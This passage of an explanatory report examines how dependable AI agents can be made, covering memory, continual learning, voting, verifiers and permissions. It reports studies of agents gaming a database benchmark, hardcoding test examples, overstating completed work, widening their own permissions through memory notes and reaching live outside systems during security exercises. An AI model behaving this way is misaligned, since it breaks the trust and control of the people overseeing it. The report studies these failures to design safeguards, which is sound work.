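Limits in code also miss unusual cases that look normal. An ordinary ticket may be for a refund of less than 500 dollars, but the two people who share the account are divorcing and disagree about who should get the money. The only sign of this may be a sentence in the customer's message, and the agent has to recognize that it matters.

### Does noticing an unfamiliar case take understanding?

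The most practical reply to the long-tail argument is that a system only has to recognise an unfamiliar case and stop safely, without solving it. A new clerk does this when she asks a supervisor about the merged airline's voucher. Stopping safely takes some planning, since an agent that cancels the old flight and gives up before booking the new one has made things worse. A scaffold can help by making the agent settle all its questions before the first step it cannot undo.

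Recognizing an unfamiliar case may itself require much of the understanding the system lacks, though. A program can flag messages that differ statistically from earlier ones, but it will flag a routine request full of spelling mistakes and let through an unusual one in standard phrasing. An agent can notice that a request lacks something only if it knows what a complete request would contain.

Human-in-Loop-Bench tests this directly. Its designers took programming and database tasks and removed information, made the request ambiguous or added a contradiction. The agent could ask a simulated user for what it needed. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, models solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when given complete information, but between 4% and 24% when the tasks had these obstacles. GPT-5.5 later got the highest score, about 29%. The models could do most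 of these tasks and could get the missing facts by asking, so the drop must come largely from failing to detect the problem or to ask the right question about it. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a related test in which a request left out a value that a tool needed, and models tended to make up a plausible one.

These results suggest that agents can't be relied on to stop by themselves, but they don't show that stopping takes general intelligence. Even a model that can spot a gap may guess because of how developers reward it. Designers can also foresee many gaps. An ordinary web form can require a travel date without understanding travel. Agents have done better where designers could list what might be missing. CAR-bench tests voice assistants for cars with 254 tasks, 98 of which need a function the assistant lacks and 56 of which are ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 got 58% of the tasks right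 on all three attempts. That is far from dependable, and the two tests are too different to compare closely, but the better result may partly reflect that a car has a fixed list of functions, unlike a software project.

Some failures occur in cases that look ordinary. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the infection first. The patients were not unusual, so a detector of unusual cases would not have flagged them. The tool was not a language model, but an agent could come to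 rely on a similarly misleading input. Comparing the tool's decisions with what later happened to the patients would expose the fault, and that takes record-keeping more than intelligence.

The reply about recognition therefore holds for some rare requests, those that look ordinary and that no designer foresaw. At a desk that gets four new requests a day, an agent could mishandle one of them and still meet a 99.9% target. Whether today's agents can do that depends on how many of the four look ordinary, which an airline could estimate by having clerks review a sample of its log.

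### How did models do on tasks that call for judgment?

Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can score. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR also tried tasks that a person has to judge. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff rated the designs.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", but that staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the same rating and writes that no design was good enough for METR to use. Neither account defines the bar. The rating and the staff's judgement could both be right if a design can be respectable work and still need too much repair to be worth adopting. A year earlier the models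 had rated "clearly below the bar", so they had improved, though not enough to produce a design METR wanted.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably similar to a task that METR (2026) used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with a collection from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the task. The collection has 287 positions and 763 critiques, and a person has rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including clarity, correctness, strength and how central the point it attacks is to the position. The model rates the same critiques, and its penalty grows as its ratings get further from the person's. For a clearly written critique, half the penalty comes from the overall rating, so a model that gives 0.7 overall where the person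 gave 0.4, and agrees on everything else, has a penalty of 0.15.

This measures agreement with a particular rater. A low score may mean that the model can't tell a good argument from a bad one, or that it weighs strength and clarity differently from the rater, as other philosophers might too. Designing tests for METR has the same difficulty, because the staff who rate a design also decide what they need. Faisal adds that there are few such tasks, which makes progress on them hard to predict. Matt Putz of METR called them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

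METR chose these tasks to find out whether AI can automate AI research. Most competent people could not design a useful test for METR either, so a system's failure to do so isn't evidence that it lacks the general intelligence of an ordinary clerk.

### Is everyday work checkable or open-ended?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks." They expect models to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their own project, CRUX, leading agents did open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

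The likely cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. A program can judge attempts at code and mathematics, but not the choice of a research question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* says the speed-up in AI progress that began around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

Evidence from software supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 METR examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but the projects could not use as it stood, because it lacked tests, ignored formatting rules or was poorly written. METR warned against relying too heavily on numbers from such a small sample. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, more checkable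 ones. Naam calculates that OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. That fits a widening gap, but METR's ratings of test designs also rose over the past year, and there is no common scale for comparing the two rates of progress.

Everyday jobs usually have parts of both kinds.

| Job | What a program can check | What takes judgment |
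|---|---|---|
| Refund | Fare rule, amount, account | Whether to make an exception |
| Hotel booking | Dates, price, confirmation | Which hotel the customer would prefer |
| Tidying files | That nothing has disappeared | Where the owner would look for a document |
| Answering a complaint | Order history, delivery date | What to concede, and in what tone |

Most of the work in refunds and bookings can be checked, and mistakes in that part, such as a wrong amount, date or account, cause most of the harm. The open-ended part often has more than one acceptable answer. A traveller may be content with any of three hotels, so an agent with mediocre taste can still do an adequate job. Poor judgment matters more in complaints, where an exception made for one customer may become a precedent for many others.

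Although a program can check these jobs, agents do not yet do them dependably, as their failures on τ-bench's airline requests show. But developers can at least use such checks to train and test agents.

Language-model systems are much further from reliably handling work that depends on an organisation's shared knowledge. AA-Briefcase tests agents on long office projects in fields such as banking operations and product management, made up of smaller tasks that draw on the same background. In the results that *AI's Reliability Gap* collects, the top model, Claude Fable 5, passed 3%. Few of these projects would be unfamiliar to people who do them for a living. An experienced employee has learned at work which spreadsheet is out of date and which manager has to approve a change, but even a brilliant newcomer would not know these things on the first morning.

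## Must a dependable system learn on the job?

Much of what an experienced employee knows began as a correction. Suppose a company's agent pays 1,000 invoices a month. One supplier, which sends five of them, prints the price before tax where other suppliers print the total, so the agent underpays it. A clerk points this out in March. Most new clerks would need to be told only once, but if nothing stores the correction, the agent underpays all five of the supplier's invoices again in April. Even if it handles the other 995 correctly, it gets only 99.5% right.

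Patel based a general argument on this weakness in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. They improved during a session as he rewrote their paragraphs, then lost the improvement when the session ended. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get better with practice. A deployed model can't do this because its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output, stay fixed. Patel concluded that companies won't be able to use models as they use employees until models have *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience.

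Karpathy made the same complaint that October, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sutskever later agreed with Patel, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Learning unfamiliar work is part of general intelligence, so if Patel is right, dependable work needs at least that part.

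Patel still held his view in 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he compares an agent that writes notes for its next session to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each student plays once and leaves written advice for the next, but no amount of advice will let the last one play well on the first try. The analogy fits skills that nobody can put into words, such as an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. It fits the invoice example much less well, because the agent can already read invoices and needed only one sentence of information.

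Patel himself expected AI to manage at least one long, fiddly job about four years before it could learn on the job as well as a person. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds for human-level learning on the job by 2032. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought other problems limited most useful tasks, such as models being confused or bad at acting as agents.

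### What can stand in for learning?

Developers have several substitutes for continual learning. The table follows the clerk's correction through each.

| Substitute | What happens to the correction | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | It stays in the text that the model reads until the session ends | The model overlooks it in a long text, or a summary leaves it out |
| Memory file | The agent writes a note, which the scaffold loads in later sessions | The note is wrong, too broad or out of date |
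| Retrieval of past cases | The scaffold stores the corrected invoice and looks for similar ones when a new invoice arrives | The search misses it, or finds a misleading one |
| Revised instructions | A developer adds a rule to the instructions for every session | Nobody notices the failure, or the rules become too many to follow |
| Fine-tuning | A developer trains the model further on corrected invoices, which changes its weights | The training damages other abilities, and nobody can easily remove one lesson |
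| New model release | The laboratory trains a model that may read odd layouts better | It arrives on the laboratory's schedule and may know nothing about this supplier |

*When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together have almost the same effect as learning. Patel's experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how this can fail. The agent summarised long sessions to save space, then sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

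When lessons are stored outside the model, someone can read, correct or delete each one. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent can in effect forget a stored lesson when newer entries push it down the search results. Lessons stored in the model's weights need no search, but they are hard to add and trace.

By late 2026 the laboratories' main products still kept what they learned from a user as text. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as relying on memory and on skills, written procedures an agent can reuse. Conversations don't update the model, as *How we teach AI models* explains, so users have to write down what they want it to remember. Improvements to the weights come with new releases, which can be slow to arrive. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally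 for four months before releasing it in June 2026.

### Do agents with a memory succeed more often?

Memory does help on tasks that recur. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system on the 97 tasks in the banking version of τ-bench. Each agent started with an empty memory and went through the whole set four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule.

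Over the four rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7% of attempts with the memory and 24.8% without it. In the first round, it solved 26 of the 97 tasks with the memory and 22 without it. By the fourth, it solved 48 with the memory, while the result without it had hardly changed. More informative feedback also helped. Mistral Large, a weaker model, rose from 6.4% to 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it was also shown the right answer after failing.

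A company would rarely get such perfect feedback, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The rules also helped little with tasks the agent hadn't tried. Late in the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agent succeeded on first attempts only about as often as the one without a memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks have little in common. Even in the fourth round, after up to three corrections on the same task, Claude Sonnet 5 failed about half the time. This supports Greenblatt's point that forgetting is only one reason agents fail.

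Other researchers have put the lessons into the weights. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, study each of its failures and write up to 24 short training examples. They used the examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the scaffold can load or remove without changing the original model. Training takes about a minute and a half on one high-end chip.

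The researchers then ran the agent three more times on each of 185 tasks it had previously failed, allowing up to two attempts per run. With adapters, it solved 18.9% of the tasks in all three runs, nearly double the original model's 9.7% with the same number of attempts. That still leaves about four in five of the old mistakes without a dependable fix. The method also lets the original model try every task first and loads an adapter only after a failure is detected, so in the invoice example, the wrong payment may already have gone out.

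Memory is less useful when the facts change. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared systems that kept their experience with the same systems starting afresh on each problem, in six fields such as sales forecasting and database queries. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A system that rises from 40 to 55 points out of 100 gains 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history left in the context. When the same model kept its own notes instead, it gained 18.2%. In one task, systems had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables changed halfway through. They often kept relying on early conclusions that were outdated or had been wrong from the start.

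*Continual Learning Exam* used longer office assignments, arranged in 120 sequences of five. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments even with feedback and a second try. But missing one requirement fails the assignment and ends the sequence, so the score reflects the difficulty of the work as well as the ability to learn. Together, these results give little support to Douglas's prediction for 2026.

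### When a correction becomes the wrong rule

Without the memory file, the invoice agent paid 995 of 1,000 invoices correctly, or 99.5%. Suppose it then writes in the file, "Amounts exclude tax, so add it before paying," but leaves out the supplier's name. If it follows the note for every invoice, it will pay the other five correctly but may overpay the 995 it used to get right.

Agents do write notes like this. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, in which the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped that step less than 1%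 of the time. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Of 599 notes, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given.

Better note-writing would solve only part of the problem. When the agents got the full record of the earlier conversation instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. The problem also affects more recent models. After reading notes from conversations with users who had been hurt by careless praise, Claude Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%.

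An agent can also relearn a bad rule after the rule is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that following a wrong rule leaves records of wrong actions, from which the agent may infer the rule again. They had agents keep only the records of what happened, write new guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discard it afterwards. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. An agent working this way could still learn from wrong payments in its records, though, unless someone marked them as wrong.

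Telling an agent that it remembers something wrongly is not enough to prevent later failures. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), retracting a false claim in conversation lowered one agent's later failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6%, while having it edit the stored notes lowered the rate to 30.3%. *StateWise* (2026) found that when a bad record was simply deleted, agents lacked information they needed for the task.

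In the invoice example, it is safer to store the fact in the company's supplier database, as the entry "price box excludes tax: yes." Ordinary code applies the entry only to invoices from that supplier, so a mistake in it can affect only five payments a month.

### Does software have to learn from its users?

Most dependable software does not learn on the job. When a tax program miscalculates an allowance, its developers learn of the error from customers, correct and test the code, and release the new version to everyone. The developer of a language-model agent can work the same way, and one fix for a supplier's unusual invoice layout could help every customer that the supplier bills.

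Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees the laboratories' efforts to train models in separate skills, such as using a browser or Excel, as a sign that human-like learners are not close. But software makers have always built skills in before release, and that may be enough for a job that changes little. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues more broadly that the current path of AI progress doesn't depend on solving continual learning.

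Patel also expects learning from use to bring diminishing returns, since the first thousand copies of a consulting agent would encounter most of what the next thousand encounter. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay replied that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations. Both can be right, because a developer with many customers will soon see the common invoice layouts but may never see one company's rule that the finance director must approve anything for the new warehouse.

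Learning in use also weakens the evidence from testing. A test result applies to the version tested, so if a model's weights change every night, Monday's result may not hold on Tuesday. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single fixed model. Patel accepts that checks before release would lose much of their meaning, and suggests that any government safety evaluations be monthly or quarterly inspections.

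Memory files create the same problem even when the weights never change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have passed the test by Liang and colleagues with an empty memory, then failed it after one chore. A company therefore has to test an agent together with its accumulated notes, and retest it after important changes to them. It could also collect proposed lessons and release them in batches, as software makers do with fixes, but the agent would repeat known mistakes until the next batch.

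### Which jobs need local learning?

A system that handles refunds under an airline's published policy needs to learn almost nothing on the job, because the airline writes the rules and can update the documents when they change. Booking hotels takes a few stored preferences, such as a price limit and a quiet room. Processing invoices takes many local facts, but most of them fit in a database that a clerk can correct. Tidying files is a less clear case, because a note can record that tax papers go in folders by year, but perhaps not where the owner would look for a half-finished letter.

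The case for continual learning is strongest where local knowledge is hard to write down. Patel still paid a person to rewrite his transcripts, although a model could technically do it, because the person learned his preferences. Long office projects often depend on unwritten knowledge too.

A company can find out whether an agent would need to learn on the job by asking an experienced employee to write a handover for a competent temporary worker. If the temp could do the job unsupervised on the first morning with only that document, the agent doesn't need to learn on the job, though someone has to keep the document up to date. If the temp would need three months beside a colleague, written notes probably won't be enough for an agent.

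## Can checks and redundancy make a dependable whole from an unreliable model?

An agent that has every fact it needs in writing will still misread some invoices. Engineers in other fields have long got dependable results from unreliable parts. Bits flip in computer memory and on communication lines all the time, but users rarely notice because the equipment adds redundant information and uses it to correct the errors. In the simplest scheme, the sender sends each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority. If noise flips 1% of bits at random, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Tripling the traffic thus cuts the error rate by a factor of more than 30, adding about one and a half nines of reliability, without any improvement to the line itself.

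If the same approach works for language models, a dependable system doesn't need a model that rarely errs, let alone one with general intelligence.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The leading models of 2025, working alone, usually succeeded with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed beyond that.

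The team's system, MAKER, splits the task into single moves. For each move, the scaffold prompts a fresh copy of the model with the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asks for the next move and the resulting position. The model never sees the rest of the history, so its earlier mistakes can't cause new ones, as they did in the running sums that Sinha and colleagues tested. The scaffold repeats the prompt until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because early tests showed both were signs of confusion.

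MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using a lead of *k* = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The run needed more than 3.1 million calls to the model. The team estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more, including reasoning models that did not make it worthwhile to use fewer votes.

The benefit of voting follows from a short argument. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If you reverse every vote in it, you get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the reversed sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as likely. That ratio is the same for every such sequence, so it is also the ratio between the chance of a wrong result and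 the chance of a right one. One of the two has to win eventually, so

chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

At *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives one error in about 970,000 steps, so a million-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. A lead of four gives one error in about 96 million steps, and the same task succeeds about 99% of the time. The table shows the lead that a million-step task needs for at least a 95% chance of success.

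| Chance that a single answer is right | Lead needed | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 40% | No lead is enough | – |

Longer tasks barely change these figures. At *p* = 0.99, a billion-step task needs a lead of six votes. Small error rates still compound, as in LeCun's argument, but a few extra votes per step more than offset this.

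### Where voting breaks down

The experiment left out planning. The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and the researchers had defined the steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program can also solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can follow clear instructions over many steps. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the Cognizant laboratory behind the work, also presents MAKER as a way to execute a known plan and leaves planning for later work. In a preliminary experiment, the model also had to decide how to break up a multiplication. With enough votes, it got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

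A refund desk has written procedures for most requests, so much of the work is already split into steps. But a person or program still has to choose the procedure, and that choice is most of the work for the voucher from the merged airline. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. MAKER counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly, which works for disk positions and refund amounts but not for letters of apology.

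The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Suppose a fare rule is worded awkwardly and the model misreads it 60% of the time, so a single answer is right 40% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by four gives the right result only about one time in six, and requiring a larger lead makes it worse. Voting makes the most common answer nearly certain to win, whether or not it is correct.

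Voting would therefore help agent B a lot, because it has an 80% chance of getting any kind of refund right, but it wouldn't help agent A, which always gets the same two kinds wrong. Real agents are somewhere in between. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task usually all pass or all fail. A vote among finished attempts can't produce a correct result if every attempt fails.

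Even MAKER had such a step at move 10,241, where it needed 18 rounds of voting to settle on the right answer. In the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2 and put disk 13 on that peg. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for this mistake. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than others that looked just like them, and they warn that one such step can make a long task fail.

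### Do different models make different mistakes?

Voting among different sources might help if each source has different weak points. Software engineers tried this long before language models, in a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the finished versions vote on each output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programmers did not communicate, but on a million random inputs their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

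In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

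Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three that voted failed on 131. But if the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been less than one. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on only 419, so most of the benefit came from outvoting an unusually bad program, and voting did not correct the mistake that many programs shared.

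*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) extends the finding to 224 programming problems and twelve models. Mixing models helped somewhat, but their programs still failed the same tests much more often than expected by chance.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones probably explains part of that shortfall, but it doesn't explain why the models agreed on the same wrong option. Choosing models with different origins may not help either. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026)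 reports that pairs of models agreed on errors 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, whether or not they shared a pre-training lineage.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why more voters soon stop helping. If the average correlation between voters is ρ, the variance of the average of *N* votes is (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) times what it would be for independent votes. The *N* votes are therefore worth only

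*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. At that level, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of answers is worth more than 1.7.

These results are compatible with MAKER's success because they involve a different kind of error. Most of GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes on the puzzle were slips. When the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. The legal questions and the geometry problem each had a plausible wrong answer that many models accepted. A company can test whether voting will help its agent by running the same cases several times and counting how often the agent repeats a mistake.

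### What a verifier adds

A few lines of code checking moves against the puzzle's rules would have rejected both wrong answers at move 10,241 without a vote, since each put a larger disk on a smaller one. A verifier like this helps because it doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the position. The main kinds of verifier differ in what they can check.

| Verifier | What it could check in a refund | What it would miss |
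|---|---|---|
| Type or rule check | The amount is a number no larger than the fare | A wrong amount below the fare |
| Tests | The agent gives the known answers to 500 past requests | Kinds of request missing from the 500 |
| Formal proof | The payment code can't refund the same ticket twice, whatever the input | Anything outside the statement that the proof covers |
| Another model as judge | The decision fits what the customer wrote | Misreadings that both models share |

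A verifier that catches nine out of ten remaining errors cuts the error rate to a tenth, provided the agent can fix those errors or pass the requests to a clerk. Three such verifiers in a row would take an agent from 80% of requests right to 99.98%, but only if each one catches nine-tenths of the errors the others let through. If all three miss the same tenth, the agent reaches only 98%, so a company gains more from adding a different kind of check than from duplicating one it already has.

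Tests can miss a lot even when the written requirements are clear. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), four models produced 644 code changes that passed the tests for the problem they were supposed to fix. A second set of tests checked other constraints stated in the task, and 221 of the changes (34%) broke at least one.

Of the verifiers in the table, only a judge model can take account of a customer's story about a funeral or a flood, but a panel of judges has the same weakness as any other vote. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-member jury drawn from its five best small judges. The best jury assessed 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone.

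### The database that stopped storing data

Verifiers check an output against someone's description of what it should be, which can omit something important. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves and retrieves values by name. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark generated its test values predictably from a starting number, or seed, so the new program kept only the seed and recalculated each value when the test requested it.

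The researchers, who include Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia of the University of California, Berkeley, trace this to two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had thought to write that a database must keep the values its users give it. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in the tests and those in real use, where nobody can predict the values. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) Less predictable test data would have narrowed the model gap but left the requirement unstated, and stating the requirement would not have made the tests any harder to cheat.

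An airline's refund desk has both gaps. The airline may forget to write down that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval, and notice only after the agent pays one without it. The simulated customers used for testing may write clearly and give their booking number, while many real customers do neither.

Formal proof doesn't close either gap. It shows that a program meets the written requirement in every situation the proof covers, which is more than any set of tests can do, but people still have to confirm that the requirement is the right one. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes how researchers compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the version that the proof checker Lean had accepted. In one place the Lean version made a stronger assumption, and so proved a weaker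 result. The researchers did not find the written proof wrong, but Lean had not verified the argument as written.

Krentsel and colleagues think nobody can generally certify that the gaps are closed in an open and changing world, except for narrow claims. A circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers has a finite list of inputs and one right answer for each, so its arithmetic can be completely specified. Working out a refund from a fare table comes close to that case, but deciding whether to waive the rule for a bereaved customer does not.

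Closing these gaps may not take general intelligence. Krentsel and colleagues do say that a human expert would probably have rejected the fake database, because engineers fill in missing requirements with common sense. That supports the view that agents lack something important, but current models can easily explain what a database is for, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole cause. The agent was trying one version after another to raise a score, and the shortcut raised it. People also exploit loopholes when their pay depends on a number.

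Better checks also solved much of the problem. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), which Krentsel and colleagues cite for the case, describes a pipeline with an auditor that looks for cheating and adds new tests. The pipeline produced a database for each of 18 sets of requirements. All 18 databases passed the tests and ran faster than the best existing product in the comparison. Without the pipeline, Claude Code either gamed the benchmark or wrote slower programs.

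People still had to decide what counted as cheating. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a process in which people with authority revise the requirements and tests whenever a failure in real use exposes a gap, and the researchers expect this to continue for the foreseeable future. Such a system depends on the general intelligence of the people who design and maintain it, although the refund desk itself can still run unsupervised.

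### Passing the examples and failing the job

An agent that can keep testing its work against the same few examples may learn to pass those examples and little else. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or repairing software. For each job, the builder got a written requirement and two example cases. The researchers then tested the finished agent on six hidden cases, which included parts of the requirement that the examples didn't cover.

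In 11 of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code. When the researchers repeated all ten jobs with more time for each case, the average score was 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

The study also compared reading code with running it. With the weakest builder excluded, a model that reviewed the source code gave an average score of 44.2 to products that earned no credit on the hidden cases and 45.8 to those that earned some. When the researchers ran the products, 58% of the runs they traced failed basic checks, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. The builders' own reports could also mislead, as 6 of 42 final reports listed work as complete when the builder's own records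 showed it was not. No report that admitted a partial failure turned out to be wrong, so an agent's admission of failure may deserve more trust than its claim of success.

Most companies could supply more than two examples, but in a smaller experiment on two of the jobs, four worked no better. A language model graded the products, and results varied a lot between attempts. One builder scored 33, 33 and 90 on the same job. The exact averages are therefore uncertain, but that variation is too small to explain a fall from 90 to 10. An airline that lets an agent practise on past requests should keep some back for the final test.

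### Making failures cheaper

Some errors will get past every check, and the damage they do depends on what the agent can do. In the earlier example of a one-dollar review, a spending limit that cuts the cost of a failure from 100,000 dollars to 50 lowers the required success rate by more than three nines, from 99.999% to 98%, without any change to the model.

Spending limits are one kind of narrow permission. Under what security engineers call least privilege, an agent has only the access its job requires, and the scaffold blocks everything else by default. A refund agent might be allowed to refund only the card that bought the ticket, and only up to the fare. It also needs a daily limit, because a thousand wrong $50 refunds cost as much as one wrong $50,000 refund.

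Ordinary software has to enforce these limits. Lorica points out that telling an agent to stay out of a sensitive system is much weaker than taking away its password. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models attempted security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a partner had set up the test environment incorrectly, so access was not blocked. In three runs, the models reached the internet and got into the live systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise.

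Developers can make other actions reversible. An agent that tidies files can move unwanted ones to a folder that empties after a month, and a booking agent can reserve a room with free cancellation. Baude got his syllabus back because Dropbox had kept a copy. But reversal only works if somebody notices the mistake in time, and nobody can take back an email or a leaked medical record.

For actions that can't be undone, such as most payments, the scaffold can stop and ask a person to confirm. Krentsel and colleagues recommend this for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Checking the date, price and name on a booking takes a traveller a few seconds and is far less work than watching the agent search for flights. But someone who has approved fifty correct payments in a row may not read the next one carefully. The payment system should also trigger the request for confirmation, rather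 than leaving it to the agent's judgment, because the agents Liang and colleagues tested often stopped asking after reading their own notes.

None of this helps with errors that stay within the limits. An agent that turns down a valid refund request has spent nothing, deleted nothing and exceeded no permission. The customer may not know that she was entitled to the money, so the airline has to find such mistakes by checking a sample of refusals.

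### When someone wants the agent to fail

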